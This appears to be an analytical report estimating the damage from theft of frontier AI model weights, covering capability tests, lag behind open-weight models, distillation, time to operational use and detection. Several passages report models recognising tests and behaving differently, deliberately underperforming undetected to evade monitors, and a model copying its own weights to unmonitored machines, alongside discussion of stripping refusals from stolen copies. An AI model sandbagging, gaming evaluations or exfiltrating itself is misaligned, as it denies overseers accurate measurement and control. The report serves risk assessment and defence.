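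The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) rightly warns that the result therefore doesn't show what anyone could do with the public version. But a thief has no reason to keep the safeguards, so in this respect the test is closer to a theft than to ordinary use. The task was also easier than a real attack because no security team was watching the network and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start.

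Twelve successes in twelve runs make it unlikely that GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate on this network is below about 78%. They are much weaker evidence about other networks, or about networks whose defenders notice the attack and respond. In short exercises that the security company Irregular ran on GPT-6 Astra for OpenAI, the model always succeeded at exploiting flaws and at simulated network attacks, but only 52% of the time at evasion, according to OpenAI. If a thief used such a model against a well-monitored network, the defenders would probably detect many of the attempts.

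How long a run takes also depends on the thief's hardware. With a model the size of the example, each agent on 16 accelerators produces about 13 tokens per second. If the test system produced 55 per second, roughly what a commercial service offers for DeepSeek's V4, the median run would take the thief up to 65 hours instead of 15, giving a defender up to two more days to notice the attack.

### Biological and chemical tests

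In OpenAI's other three tests of practical biology, GPT-6 Astra did better than an 80th-percentile expert at troubleshooting virology experiments and unpublished laboratory procedures, but worse at correcting errors in published procedures. OpenAI treats the model as "High" in biology and chemistry but short of "Critical", the level at which a model could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat.

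OpenAI also ran some of the Critical tests on a version of the model without refusals, which is the version an assessor needs. When predicting how mutations change a protein's function, the ordinary model scored 0.40 and the version without refusals scored 0.35, against a threshold of 0.60. When predicting which coronaviruses can enter which animals' cells, they scored 0.42 and 0.45, against a threshold of 0.75. So removing the refusals uncovered no hidden ability in these tests. But the small difference is not very reassuring, because the tasks are fairly harmless stand-ins for weapons work and the ordinary model may seldom refuse them.

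Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reaches a similar rating. The company treats the model as able to help with known chemical and biological weapons but not with new ones, because its weaknesses limit how far it can replace scarce human experts. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, an earlier model, the same rating, but called the judgement much less clear than for the models before it and said that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. If someone stole Mythos 5, the assessor should give that statement more weight than the rating, because a state weapons programme is a well-resourced attacker and would have the model without its safeguards.

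None of these scores measures whether someone could carry out the laboratory work with the model's help. OpenAI says studies of people doing such work might still change its High rating.

### How the tests can go wrong

OpenAI calls its results a lower bound because better prompting, further fine-tuning, longer runs or different agent software might draw out more capability. There are few public measurements of how much more. Wallace and colleagues tried several extra methods to make gpt-oss better at hacking, including training it on a stronger model's successful solutions and having it choose among several possible next steps. None improved results by more than four percentage points.

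A developer can't safely assume that the same four-point correction applies to other models. The researchers gave gpt-oss only basic tools, and it often failed to use them properly. A stronger model might gain more from good tools because it makes fewer such mistakes, or it might gain less because it needs less help.

Repeated attempts can make a larger difference. In one of Irregular's test suites, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 59% of attempts on average but solved nine of the ten challenges at least once. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve three quarters of the professional set. A thief looking for flaws in published code can fail hundreds of times unnoticed, but that many failures on a live network would probably alert the defenders.

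Testing conditions can also affect what an assessor concludes about the same model. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 86 of 226 challenges on real systems but, according to OpenAI, never succeeded against a fully hardened target. When OpenAI's experts gave it web access, a very high reasoning setting and up to 64 subagents to direct, it developed working attacks on a widely used browser and a hardened operating-system kernel. The browser attack took 29 hours, plus another 12 to adapt it to the official release. The targets may have differed in difficulty, so better conditions may not explain the whole gap. Still, an assessor with only Irregular's results might have told the makers of hardened software that the model posed little risk to them.

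A test can also overestimate what the thief could do. OpenAI trained gpt-oss with its own best methods, which most criminal groups couldn't match. The assessor therefore needs to run the test twice, once with the best available methods to set an upper limit, and once with only the tools and budget the thief is assumed to have.

Scores may also be too high because the model has memorised the answers. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in a browser component into working attacks. In one task it failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then used a different one from memory. OpenAI rebuilt the test with flaws that became public after the model's training data ended, and the score fell to 39%, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. The memorised flaws are still useful to a thief attacking machines with old, unpatched software, but the lower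 score is a better guide to the danger for organisations that install patches promptly.

A harder problem is that the model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so testers could miss dangerous abilities. In Anthropic's behavioural audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts showed signs that the model had internally treated the situation as a test and let this affect a real choice. The forum user cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gives little or no estimate of how, or in which direction, this changes the model's behaviour. The audits examined conduct rather than maximum ability, so an assessor can't use the 43% figure to decide how far to adjust a hacking score.

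Models can also underperform deliberately. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra could do this undetected in adversarial tests, where testers push a model to evade its monitors. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists, as one limit of its assessment, the possibility that a model has stronger hidden abilities than the company believes. If a model held back only when it recognised a test, the thief would get better results than the developer did. Fine-tuning the copy on the task should help, because training that rewards success makes it harder for the model to hold back. The developer can also present the same task once as an obvious test and once as ordinary work, and investigate any difference in the results.

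### When the results expire

A stolen model can become more capable over time because the methods for using it improve. Bengio and colleagues note that improvements in AI increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after a model's initial training. A thief can apply many of these to a stolen model, including ones that researchers publish months after the theft. Every test result therefore needs a date and a description of the tools and training used.

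At the success rate assumed earlier, a thief with 16 accelerators needs about 25 days to find a serious flaw. Suppose that six months after the theft, someone releases agent software that makes the model five times as successful. The same thief would then need about five days, and a warning plan based on the original test would leave software makers too little time.

The developer can repeat the test because it still has the model. It should repeat it when better agent software or a better fine-tuning method appears, and when investigators learn that the thief has obtained more accelerators or hired skilled engineers. It should also repeat the comparison when a stronger open-weight model appears, because the stolen model may then add less than before. The developer therefore has to keep the stolen version and its software working, even after it would normally have retired the model.

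## What does the thief gain over the models it already had?

The stolen model may be very dangerous and the theft may still do little harm, if the thief already had something nearly as good. Added capability is what the thief can do with the stolen model beyond what its best alternative already allowed. For any one task:

> added capability = result with the stolen model − result with the best alternative

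The results for the stolen model and the free model have to assume the same thief, with the same accelerators, engineers and starting date. Suppose the stolen model writes fraudulent messages that deceive 10% of the people who read them, and a free model's messages deceive 9.8%. The public already had good reason to worry about fraud before the theft, and the theft adds only slightly to it.

### Why a small average gap can still matter

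A stolen model that is only slightly more reliable than the thief's existing models can be much more useful for tasks that are worth nothing until they are finished. An attack on a company network, for example, may take 32 steps in a row. If a model gets each step right 90% of the time, and the steps are independent, it completes the attack in 0.9³², or 3%, of its attempts. At 98% per step, it succeeds in 52%, about fifteen times as often. Real agents can retry failed steps, which reduces the effect, but test results show a similar pattern.

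*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), from the British and American government institutes that test AI models, gives K3 a score of 32% on ExploitBench, which awards credit for each stage on the way to a working attack. K3 did not reach the last stage, running its own code on the target, for any of the 41 flaws, while the best models reached it for 20 on average. Memorised flaws later inflated GPT-6 Astra's score on the same test, so memorisation may also explain part of this gap.

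K3 also finished the institutes' simulated 32-step attack in one of ten attempts, while the best publicly released closed models finished it in six or seven. Whether that difference matters depends on the target. The simulated network had no defenders. If K3's true success rate is one in ten, a thief who can try ten times on such a network has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. On a network where the first failure alerts a security team, the thief needs a more reliable model.

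The assessor therefore needs a list of tasks that the stolen model does reliably and the alternative doesn't. If the thief took GPT-6 Astra, the list would probably include attacking the hardened Zero Energy network, which Astra's predecessor never managed to do.

### How far behind are the free models?

For most thieves, the best alternative is an open-weight model. One measure of the difference is how long ago closed models were equally good. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days from when a publicly available closed model first matched an open-weight model's score, on an index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, to when the open-weight model's files became public. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. By 3 December the lag was 93 days, because nobody had published a better open-weight model. Amazon's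 Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was about six months behind.

Other measures give longer lags. In May 2026, Epoch AI put the average lag since January at four months on its own index of general ability. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found a lag of about 4.4 months in the length of task, measured in human working time, that models can complete with a 50% success rate. That length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models, so they can handle tasks about 2^(4.4 ÷ 5.5), or 1.74, times as long as open models can.

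AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that open-weight models of mid-2026 lag the frontier in hacking by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 through most of 2025. CAISI, the American institute, judged that the better of those models, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, was probably the strongest open-weight model at hacking when it was released, but still significantly weaker than the best closed American models. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported that lag for its successor, GLM-5.3. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of its studies, adds a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly.

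| What the test measures | Open-weight model | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| General ability | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release, 93 by 3 December | Raschka |
| General ability | Amazon Ergo | 175 days at release | Raschka |
| General ability | Best at each date, from January 2026 | 4 months on average | Epoch AI |
| Length of task | Fitted trend | 4.4 months | Mozilla |
| Hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
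| Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months | Barry |
| Furniture assembly from photographs | Several | About 7 months | Epoch AI |

These figures show no clear trend. Mozilla found that the length of the tasks open models can complete doubles every 3.9 months. If open and closed models both kept improving at their measured rates, open models would catch up in about 11 months. But Epoch AI's estimate of open models' average lag in general ability rose from about three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026. AISI warned that its result did not predict whether open-weight models would match the large jump in hacking ability that closed models made in April.

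The tests are also biased in both directions. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models because it did little to get the best out of them. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that closed models tend to be more robust and more useful than open ones with similar scores. If so, the lag in test scores understates what a thief gains on long, messy jobs. It seems reasonable to assume a lead of two to seven months for a stolen model that was already on sale, towards the upper end if the thief wants it for hacking. If the model was unreleased and the developer planned to release it in three months, the assessor should add three months to the lead.

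The assessor also needs to know what the free model can already do, which a lag in months doesn't show. According to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026), GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once in tests by Irregular, the best result the firm had recorded for an openly available model. Epoch AI also used it to turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working one-click attacks before users had received the fixes, at roughly $1,000 each. A thief doesn't need stolen weights to produce attacks of this kind.

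### Paid access and the thief's own models

If the stolen model was on sale, the thief could already have used it as a customer, under a false name if necessary. The benefit of having the weights then depends partly on how good the external safeguards are. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests but never worked against safeguarded Claude models. The researchers work for Anthropic, which sells Claude, and a determined attacker would try more than simple techniques. Still, the results suggest that paid access to Claude is a poor substitute for its weights if the thief wants help with an attack.

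A thief can also keep using a stolen copy indefinitely, whereas a developer or a government can end paid access overnight. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) describes one such cutoff on 12 June 2026. The US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all customers worldwide, which would not have affected a thief with its own copy.

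A thief that builds models may also have unreleased ones that outsiders can't measure. Raschka notes that companies may reach a given score with private models before they release anything, and this applies to Chinese developers as much as to American ones. If Moonshot received the stolen weights, the right comparison would be with its best internal model, which may be ahead of K3.1 Pro. The assessor has to rely on intelligence services for information about that model, or use the published one and accept that the estimate of added capability is probably too high.

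### Distillation

A company can also narrow the gap by distillation, training its own model on another model's outputs. In September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI published an advisory on this, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. They accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

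The agencies say the companies reached the models through resellers that hide their customers' identities and through a grey market of relay services known as "transfer stations". They bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers. When one route stopped working, their software switched to another. The agencies conclude that distillation is the core of these companies' strategy and significantly shortens the time they need to build a model.

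The advisory's dates raise some doubt about its details. It lists the models that DeepSeek allegedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. The list includes GPT-5, released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released that September. R1 appeared in early 2025. Later versions of DeepSeek's models might explain some of the mismatch, but they don't fit the stated period.

Kimi K3 matters more for estimating the size of the gap. Moonshot released the model on 16 July 2026 and promised the weights by 27 July. *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (Fedasiuk, 2026) recounts that, within a week of the release, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said Moonshot had built a sophisticated platform to copy Anthropic's Fable model without detection. The September advisory repeats the charge, citing "significant" Fable 5 data. But by Raschka's dates, Fable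 5 had been available for only about five weeks when K3 came out, and Anthropic had switched it off for part of that time. Moonshot could have used the data for fine-tuning late in K3's development, but the data is less likely to explain the whole model. Closed models had first reached K3's score in late April, before Fable 5 was available as a product.

Fedasiuk argues more generally that distillation explains less of China's progress than many in Washington believe. He attributes R1's efficiency mainly to a change in reinforcement learning and calls Moonshot's work on agent swarms homegrown. He thinks blocking distillation would slow Chinese companies but not stop them. The disagreement affects the damage estimate. If the agencies are right and developers block distillation, the open-weight lag should grow and stolen weights will become more valuable. If Fedasiuk is right, the lag should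 grow less.

### What the weights add for each purpose

The best alternative also depends on the thief's goal. In a short blog post, *Why Steal Model Weights?*, Banerjee lists reasons for a theft and finds some of them weak. The list is a useful starting point because it separates purposes that are easy to confuse.

**Selling access** to the stolen model would gain the thief little. Banerjee doubts that even a state such as Russia could match OpenAI's prices, since it lacks the accelerators and the economies of scale. If the stolen model was better than anything on sale, the developer could release its own best model and win the customers back. A thief could still find buyers among people the developer refuses to serve, but those buyers would be paying for the lack of safeguards, and the damage would be whatever they do with the model.

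The gain for misuse ranges from almost nothing to very large. Small open-weight models may already be enough for fraud and propaganda, and the GLM-5.3 results show that some serious hacking is possible without stolen weights. The thief gains most when the stolen model can do something open-weight models can't yet do, such as reliably attack hardened networks. For biological weapons, the assessor has to compare the stolen model with the best open-weight model, with safeguards removed from both, because published estimates of how far open-weight models lag in hacking don't show how far they lag in biology.

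**Resale to states.** Banerjee thinks a country might pay $100 million or more but doubts that the weights are worth that much if free models are only a couple of months behind. A buyer also couldn't be sure that the thief hadn't sold the same files to others. Resale increases the damage mainly when the buyer has more accelerators or better engineers than the thief. The assessor then has to repeat the comparison for the buyer, whose alternatives may be different.

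Banerjee expects a thief to learn little from the weights about how the developer built the model, beyond its architecture, unless the developer trained the model on its internal documents. In that case, the thief might get trade secrets by asking the model for them, though a reader who commented on the post doubts this would work.

Banerjee's list leaves out distillation, where the weights would add a great deal. A paying customer normally sees only the finished text, while someone running the weights can record the probability of every possible next token and all of the model's written reasoning. The three agencies advise developers to alter their answers subtly when they suspect distillation, but stolen weights make that defence useless. The thief could also produce training data quickly, since 2,000 accelerators running the example model can generate a billion tokens in under an hour.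 A rival developer could therefore use the stolen weights to improve its own next model without having to run the stolen one for long.

**Publication.** Publishing the files for ideological reasons adds nothing to the thief's own capability, but it benefits everyone who downloads them. If the model was the best one on sale, they would get its capability two to seven months earlier than they otherwise would have. Banerjee thinks states are unlikely to publish, since being caught would harm them diplomatically. The developer could recognise a published copy if, for example, it had trained the model to react to a secret passphrase.

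Banerjee also raises the possibility that the model itself is the thief, copying its weights to machines where nobody monitors it. The comparison with open-weight models is then mostly irrelevant, because the model isn't choosing the best tool for a job.

### A model that speeds up AI research

Banerjee sees the most value in an unreleased model that accelerates AI research, because outsiders can't buy access to it or train their own models on its outputs. In his invented example, OpenAI has a "GPT-8" that makes its research five times as fast, and a lagging country steals it to get the same speedup.

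The thief's gain is the research it completes beyond what its existing models would have made possible. Suppose the thief uses the stolen model for four months at five times normal speed and completes 20 months' worth of work. If its best alternative would have doubled its speed, it would have completed eight months' worth anyway, so the theft gained it 12 months of research. A comparison with unaided researchers would put the gain at 16 months. The developer, working at the same fivefold speed, also completes 20 months' worth in that time, so the thief has stopped falling further behind but hasn't caught up. Banerjee expects such a theft to make it dramatically easier for a country to leapfrog the leader, but doing so would also require more accelerators, better ideas or a pause by the developer.

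*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, is the best-known treatment of such a theft. In it, the leading American company keeps Agent-2 for its own use, which roughly triples the pace of its progress in AI methods. China steals the model's weights in February 2027, but by March the company has a much better successor, Agent-3. The scenario is a forecast and its threefold speed-up is a judgement, so an assessor shouldn't use either as a measurement. The sequence of events still illustrates how a developer whose research is accelerating will also replace the stolen model sooner.

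The real speed-up is hard to measure because a model may do some parts of research much better than others. If it made half of the work instantaneous and left the other half unchanged, research would only double in speed. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a small test of this unevenness. Epoch AI gave six current models 11 realistic tasks from its own work, with one attempt at each and no human help. The best closed models did well at coding and data analysis but worse at designing informative experiments and interpreting the results. The open-weight models struggled even with well-defined tasks. Epoch AI doesn't build frontier models, and stronger models have appeared since October, but the result suggests that the gap between closed and open-weight models may be wider in research than on general indexes.

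The developer can estimate the thief's gain better than outsiders can. It can compare how fast its own teams work when using the stolen model and when using the best open-weight model, then lower the estimate if the thief has fewer accelerators to run experiments.

### How the gain shrinks

The lead starts to run out on the day of the theft, whether or not the thief is using the model. If free models will catch up in six months and the thief needs two months to put the model to use, it has four months left:

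> useful time = lead − delay

If the gap in ability closes steadily over six months, a thief delayed by two months loses more than a third of the total gain, because the gap is widest at the start. The thief gets 4/6 of the time at 4/6 of the original average gap, or 44% of the total gain. If the gain instead depends on a threshold, it stays at full size until a free model crosses the same threshold, and the thief keeps 67%.

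| Delay | Useful time from a six-month lead | Share of gain left, steadily closing gap | Share of gain left, threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 5 months | 69% | 83% |
| 2 months | 4 months | 44% | 67% |
| 4 months | 2 months | 11% | 33% |

Claude Mythos Preview shows how quickly a lead can shrink. Anthropic announced it in April 2026 as the first model that could build sophisticated attacks from start to finish on its own. By late September, Fasano and colleagues wrote that such models "have now arrived" outside the company's control, in the form of GLM-5.3. Epoch AI's hacking index gives GLM-5.3 a score of 160 and Mythos Preview 165, though Mantell and Stewart warn that some of the scores rest on few tests. By that index, a thief who had taken Mythos Preview in April would still have had a small advantage in October, when the best closed models had reached 171.

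Defenders can shorten the lead as well. Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to Mythos Preview, and they used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. A thief with the same model could no longer exploit the flaws they repaired. A developer that discovers a theft early can likewise give defenders access to the stolen model, or to a better one.

The thief can keep benefiting from what it did with the stolen model after free models catch up. A hidden way into a power company's network still works after a free model could have found the same flaw, and research results remain useful after the model that produced them is obsolete.

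## How long does it take to put a stolen model to use?

The time to operational use is the delay that shortens the thief's lead. In that time the thief has to move and check the files, obtain hardware, get the model to run correctly, remove its refusals, connect it to tools and prepare the operation. Adding up separate estimates for these six steps would overstate the total, because a thief with enough people can do some of them at the same time and some before the theft.

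### Which work has to wait

A thief can rent or buy accelerators before the theft. It can also build its agent software in advance and test it on an open-weight model, since the same agent programs work with models from different companies.

Much of the operation can also be prepared in advance. A criminal group that wants to attack company networks can get access from other criminals who specialise in breaking in. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) summarises a year of investigations by Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm. It reports that the median time between a break-in and the hand-over to a second group fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, because the group that breaks in now often installs the second group's tools straight away.

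Other work has to happen in order. The thief can't run the model until the files have arrived, although its engineers can start on the software as soon as they know the architecture. Removing refusals before the model runs correctly is risky, because nobody could tell a software fault from damage done by the fine-tuning. The last trials of the operation need the finished model. This gives:

> time to operational use = moving the files + getting the model to run correctly + removing refusals + final trials

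Hardware, tools and early preparations add to the total only if they take longer than the work going on alongside them.

Some purposes need fewer steps. A rival developer that wants training data can start generating it once the model runs, because most of it comes from requests the model never refuses. A thief who wants to publish the files is done once they are uploaded.

A thief can also shorten the transfer by compressing the model's files, but would then have to repair the model with further training. Compressing the example model to 300 gigabytes would cut an 18-day transfer to less than three days. Brown and colleagues used a billion tokens to repair a model with 1.5 billion parameters. If the example model needed as many tokens, the repair would take two to seven hours on the 230 accelerators that full retraining requires. A thief with only 16 accelerators could not do that kind of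 training.

### Models that have leaked before

Meta offered its LLaMA language models to approved researchers on 24 February 2023, and about a week later somebody posted the files on the message board 4chan. According to *Runaway LLaMA*, users quickly put copies on other sites, Meta filed takedown requests, and one person ran the largest, 65-billion-parameter version on a single Nvidia A100. Willison (2023), in *Large language models are having their Stable Diffusion moment*, recorded much of what came next.

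| Date in 2023 | Days after the leak | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 10 March | 7 | The programmer Georgi Gerganov publishes llama.cpp, a program that runs LLaMA on a MacBook with weights rounded to four bits |
| 11 March | 8 | Willison has run the two smallest versions on a laptop |
| 12 March | 9 | The smallest version runs on a Raspberry Pi, a very cheap computer, at ten seconds per token |
| 13 March | 10 | The smallest version runs on a phone; Stanford researchers announce a retrained version |
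| 16 March | 13 | A company has repeated the retraining |

*Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023) describes how Stanford researchers fine-tuned LLaMA, which only continued text, to follow instructions. They spent less than $500 generating 52,000 examples with an OpenAI model and less than $100 fine-tuning the smallest LLaMA on them, which took three hours on eight A100s. In a blind comparison by five of the researchers, the fine-tuned model beat the OpenAI model 90 times and lost 89 times. The researchers could have got LLaMA from Meta legitimately, and they don't say which copy they used, but anyone with the leaked files could have done the same fine-tuning. By 16 March the hosting company Replicate had published instructions for it, according to Willison's *Train and run Stanford Alpaca on your own machine* (2023).

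On or about 28 January 2024, a user called "Miqu Dev" posted a Mistral model on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, and a link appeared on 4chan the same day. VentureBeat reported that Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed within days that an employee of an early customer had leaked it. The leaked copy had rounded weights, but by then somebody had converted it back into an unrounded format, which is easier to fine-tune. The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* reports that in most early tests by users, the model matched or beat the best one Mistral had published.

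NovelAI, which sells AI-generated stories and pictures, is the only one of the three that hackers stole from. It launched its image service on 3 October 2022. Three days later, hackers broke into its server and released the model with its training code, according to *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Market Equilibrium* (Zhang, Yuan and Xiong, 2023). The *International AI Safety Report* states that no theft of weights had been confirmed by December 2025. It evidently leaves this case out, perhaps because a small image model is so far from the frontier.

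Zhang and colleagues also measured an effect of the theft on the market for commissioned art. Nobody has measured the effects of the other leaks. People in China had little access to foreign image services, but the stolen model and instructions for running it soon spread on Chinese social media. On a Chinese site where customers commission artists, the researchers compared orders for character drawings, which the model could produce, with orders for wallpapers, which it couldn't. They report that the price of character drawings fell by 64% and the number of orders rose by 121%.

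Those percentages are wrong because the researchers took them directly from changes in logarithms, a shortcut that works only for small changes. Converted properly, the results mean prices fell by about 47% and orders more than tripled. The comparison also has only one category of picture on each side, so anything else that affected character drawings that autumn would look like an effect of the theft. Still, it is a reminder that publishing stolen files can matter most in places where the developer never sold the model.

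These cases show how quickly people can work when they face very few obstacles. The smallest LLaMA takes up 4 gigabytes once its weights are rounded, a five-hundredth of the example model's 2 terabytes. LLaMA's architecture was public, Mistral had retrained its model from Meta's published Llama 2, and NovelAI had built on the public image model Stable Diffusion. Thousands of enthusiasts also shared their fixes openly, while a thief working in secret has only its own engineers. A thief who has to adapt software to a large, unfamiliar model would therefore need at least the week it took to get LLaMA running on laptops. A thief who also took the developer's inference software, and has the chips it was written for, could skip this work and be faster.

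Using a model in an operation also takes much more work than getting it to answer questions on a laptop. All three cases are known because somebody published the files, so the cases give no evidence about thieves who keep a model to themselves.

### How long new open-weight models take

A more current measure is how long outsiders take to get a newly published large model running. They can often run one on the day of its release, as with DeepSeek's V4 on both Nvidia's and Huawei's chips, because somebody wrote the necessary code beforehand, presumably with the developer's help. An assessor who counted from the release date would therefore leave out most of the work a thief has to do.

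The problems that engineers had to fix after release are better evidence. Nvidia's inference program produced corrupted text from V4 for more than a week, even though Nvidia's engineers had full documentation. The Han brothers needed about a week to track down the errors in public versions of Gemma. V4 was almost unusable on AMD's chips at first and took nearly a month to become reasonably fast. Before V4, chipmakers other than Nvidia had typically taken months to support a new DeepSeek model.

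A thief without the developer's software probably needs one to six weeks to put the model to use on Nvidia chips and one to four months on Huawei's. These ranges are judgements based on the cases above, and AI agents that write and test code will shorten both. A thief who has the software and suitable Nvidia chips might need only two or three days.

### What sets the pace

The table estimates how many days a criminal group with 16 rented Nvidia accelerators and a leading state would each need to put a stolen model to use. The early figures assume that the thief also took the inference software and prepared everything possible beforehand. Only the file transfer times are calculated. The other figures are rough judgements that an assessor should replace with evidence from the case.

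| Work that has to happen in order | Criminal group, early | Criminal group, late | Leading state, early | Leading state, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving and checking the files | 1 | 18 | 1 | 18 |
| Getting the model to run correctly on Nvidia chips | 3 | 42 | 2 | 14 |
| Removing refusals and testing the result | 3 | 14 | 2 | 7 |
| Final trials and the decision to go ahead | 3 | 14 | 7 | 90 |
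| **Total days** | **10** | **88** | **12** | **129** |

Engineering is the slowest step for the criminal group. If it took only the weights, its few engineers could spend six weeks looking for faults that a large company would find in two. Renting accelerators under a false name might take a week or two, but the group can do that while the files are arriving. Once the model works, the group has little reason to wait, because it wants money and the model's advantage is shrinking.

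A leading state has plenty of engineers, so its own decisions are more likely to cause delays. Officials have to choose which agency gets the model, keep the theft secret from most of their own staff, and check that the files aren't a trap. They may also save the model for a target that justifies the risk of exposure.

Porting the model to Huawei's chips probably won't delay a state's first use of it, because sixteen Nvidia accelerators are enough to start and a state can easily find those. The port can continue in the meantime, and it affects when the state can run the model on a large scale. An assessor should therefore give two dates, one for first use and one for use on hundreds of thousands of chips.

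A state that had already learned the architecture from an employee and adapted its software before the weights arrived could need less time than even the early totals. In the earlier example, software makers needed 45 days to repair the worst flaws. A thief ready in 10 or 12 days would have more than a month to exploit them, even if the developer noticed the theft at once.

### When the developer finds out late

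The clock starts at the theft, but the developer can warn nobody until it discovers what happened:

> warning time = time to operational use − time from theft to discovery

A negative result means that the thief could have started before anyone knew about the theft.

In Mandiant's investigations in 2025, intruders went unnoticed for a median of 14 days, up from 11 the year before. That figure covers all intruders, including extortionists, who have to reveal themselves to get paid. The median was 122 days both for espionage groups and for North Korean IT workers, who get hired under false identities. Kutscher also describes a hidden access program called BRICKSTORM that stayed in place for nearly 400 days in some cases. It runs on network devices such as routers, which ordinary security software doesn't monitor.

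These times count from the break-in. The intruder may need weeks to reach the weights, so the theft may be more recent. The table shows the warning time if the developer discovers the theft after 14, 61 or 122 days. The 61-day case assumes that a spy takes the weights halfway through a 122-day intrusion.

| Time to operational use | Discovered after 14 days | After 61 days | After 122 days |
|---|---|---|---|
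| 10 days | −4 | −51 | −112 |
| 60 days | 46 | −1 | −62 |
| 120 days | 106 | 59 | −2 |

Software makers get their 45 days in only three of the nine results. In an espionage case, then, the thief has probably had time to start using the model by the day the theft is discovered.

The true figures may be better or worse than Mandiant's. An AI developer that limits outgoing traffic may notice 2 terabytes leaving sooner than an ordinary company would notice a few stolen documents. But Mandiant can only count intrusions that somebody eventually found. In 48% of its cases, the victim first learned of the intrusion from outside, and outsiders would have nothing to report if the thief never used the model visibly.

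Late discovery also makes it harder to date the theft. Companies commonly keep logs for 90 days, but the median espionage intrusion is discovered after 122, so more than half of espionage victims with such logs would have lost the record of how the intruder got in. In that case, the assessor should count from the earliest day the intruder could have reached the files. That day can't be before the developer finished that version of the model, which may narrow the range considerably if the model is recent.

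### Signs that the thief has started

A developer can mark each copy of the weights with a hidden identifier. Brown and colleagues spread a 128-bit message, recording the time and the server, over randomly chosen weights in one layer. Adding it took a tenth of a second on one accelerator. After fine-tuning on 1.2 million tokens, less than 3% of the stored bits had changed, and an error-correcting code recovered the whole message. The message could tell investigators when the copy left, and so how long the thief has had it. But the researchers did not test deliberate attempts to erase the mark, and a thief might well fine-tune on more text than they did.

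Investigators can read a watermark only if they have the stolen file. They could get it if the thief published the weights or sold them to an informant, or if police seized a server that held them. If a state keeps the weights on its own machines, nobody outside can check them. Mensch said that Mistral's leaked model carried a watermark, and the company traced the leak to a customer within days, but he did not say that it used the watermark to do so.

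The model's output is easier to obtain but harder to interpret. Taori and colleagues watermarked the text from their public Alpaca demonstration so that others could recognise some of it. They acknowledged that anyone with the weights could avoid the watermark, because it was added by the software that picks the tokens. A trained behaviour, such as a reaction to a secret passphrase, is copied along with the weights, but an investigator has to be able to send the model a message to test for it. Similar style or similar mistakes prove little, since a model that another company trained on the developer's outputs would produce similar text without any theft.

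Attacks are the remaining sign that the model is in use. The assessor should take it seriously if someone breaks into several hardened networks in a week using methods that only the stolen model had shown in tests. An attack through a previously unknown flaw is weak evidence by itself, because such attacks were routine before any theft. Kutscher estimates that attackers on average start exploiting a flaw seven days before the software's maker releases a patch. Attacks may also be harder to trace to a stolen model than to the stolen NSA hacking tools. Investigators could recognise those tools because attackers reused the same code, but a model can write new code for every target. Attacks also become weaker evidence over time, as other models gain the same abilities.

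Criminals are more likely than states to reveal a theft, because a thief who wants to sell something has to tell buyers about it, while a state seeking an advantage over its rivals has good reason to keep quiet. ITPro's *GitHub internal repositories exfiltrated via malicious VS Code extension* reports that hackers took about 3,800 internal code repositories from GitHub in 2026, and that a group called TeamPCP claimed the theft and offered the data for sale.

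People can use a model without the developer noticing, even while the developer still controls it. Fortune (2026) reported that the outsiders who gained access to Claude Mythos Preview in April had used it continuously since its release, though not for cyberattacks. Anthropic took about two weeks to find out, and it would be far less likely to notice a stolen copy running on somebody else's machines.

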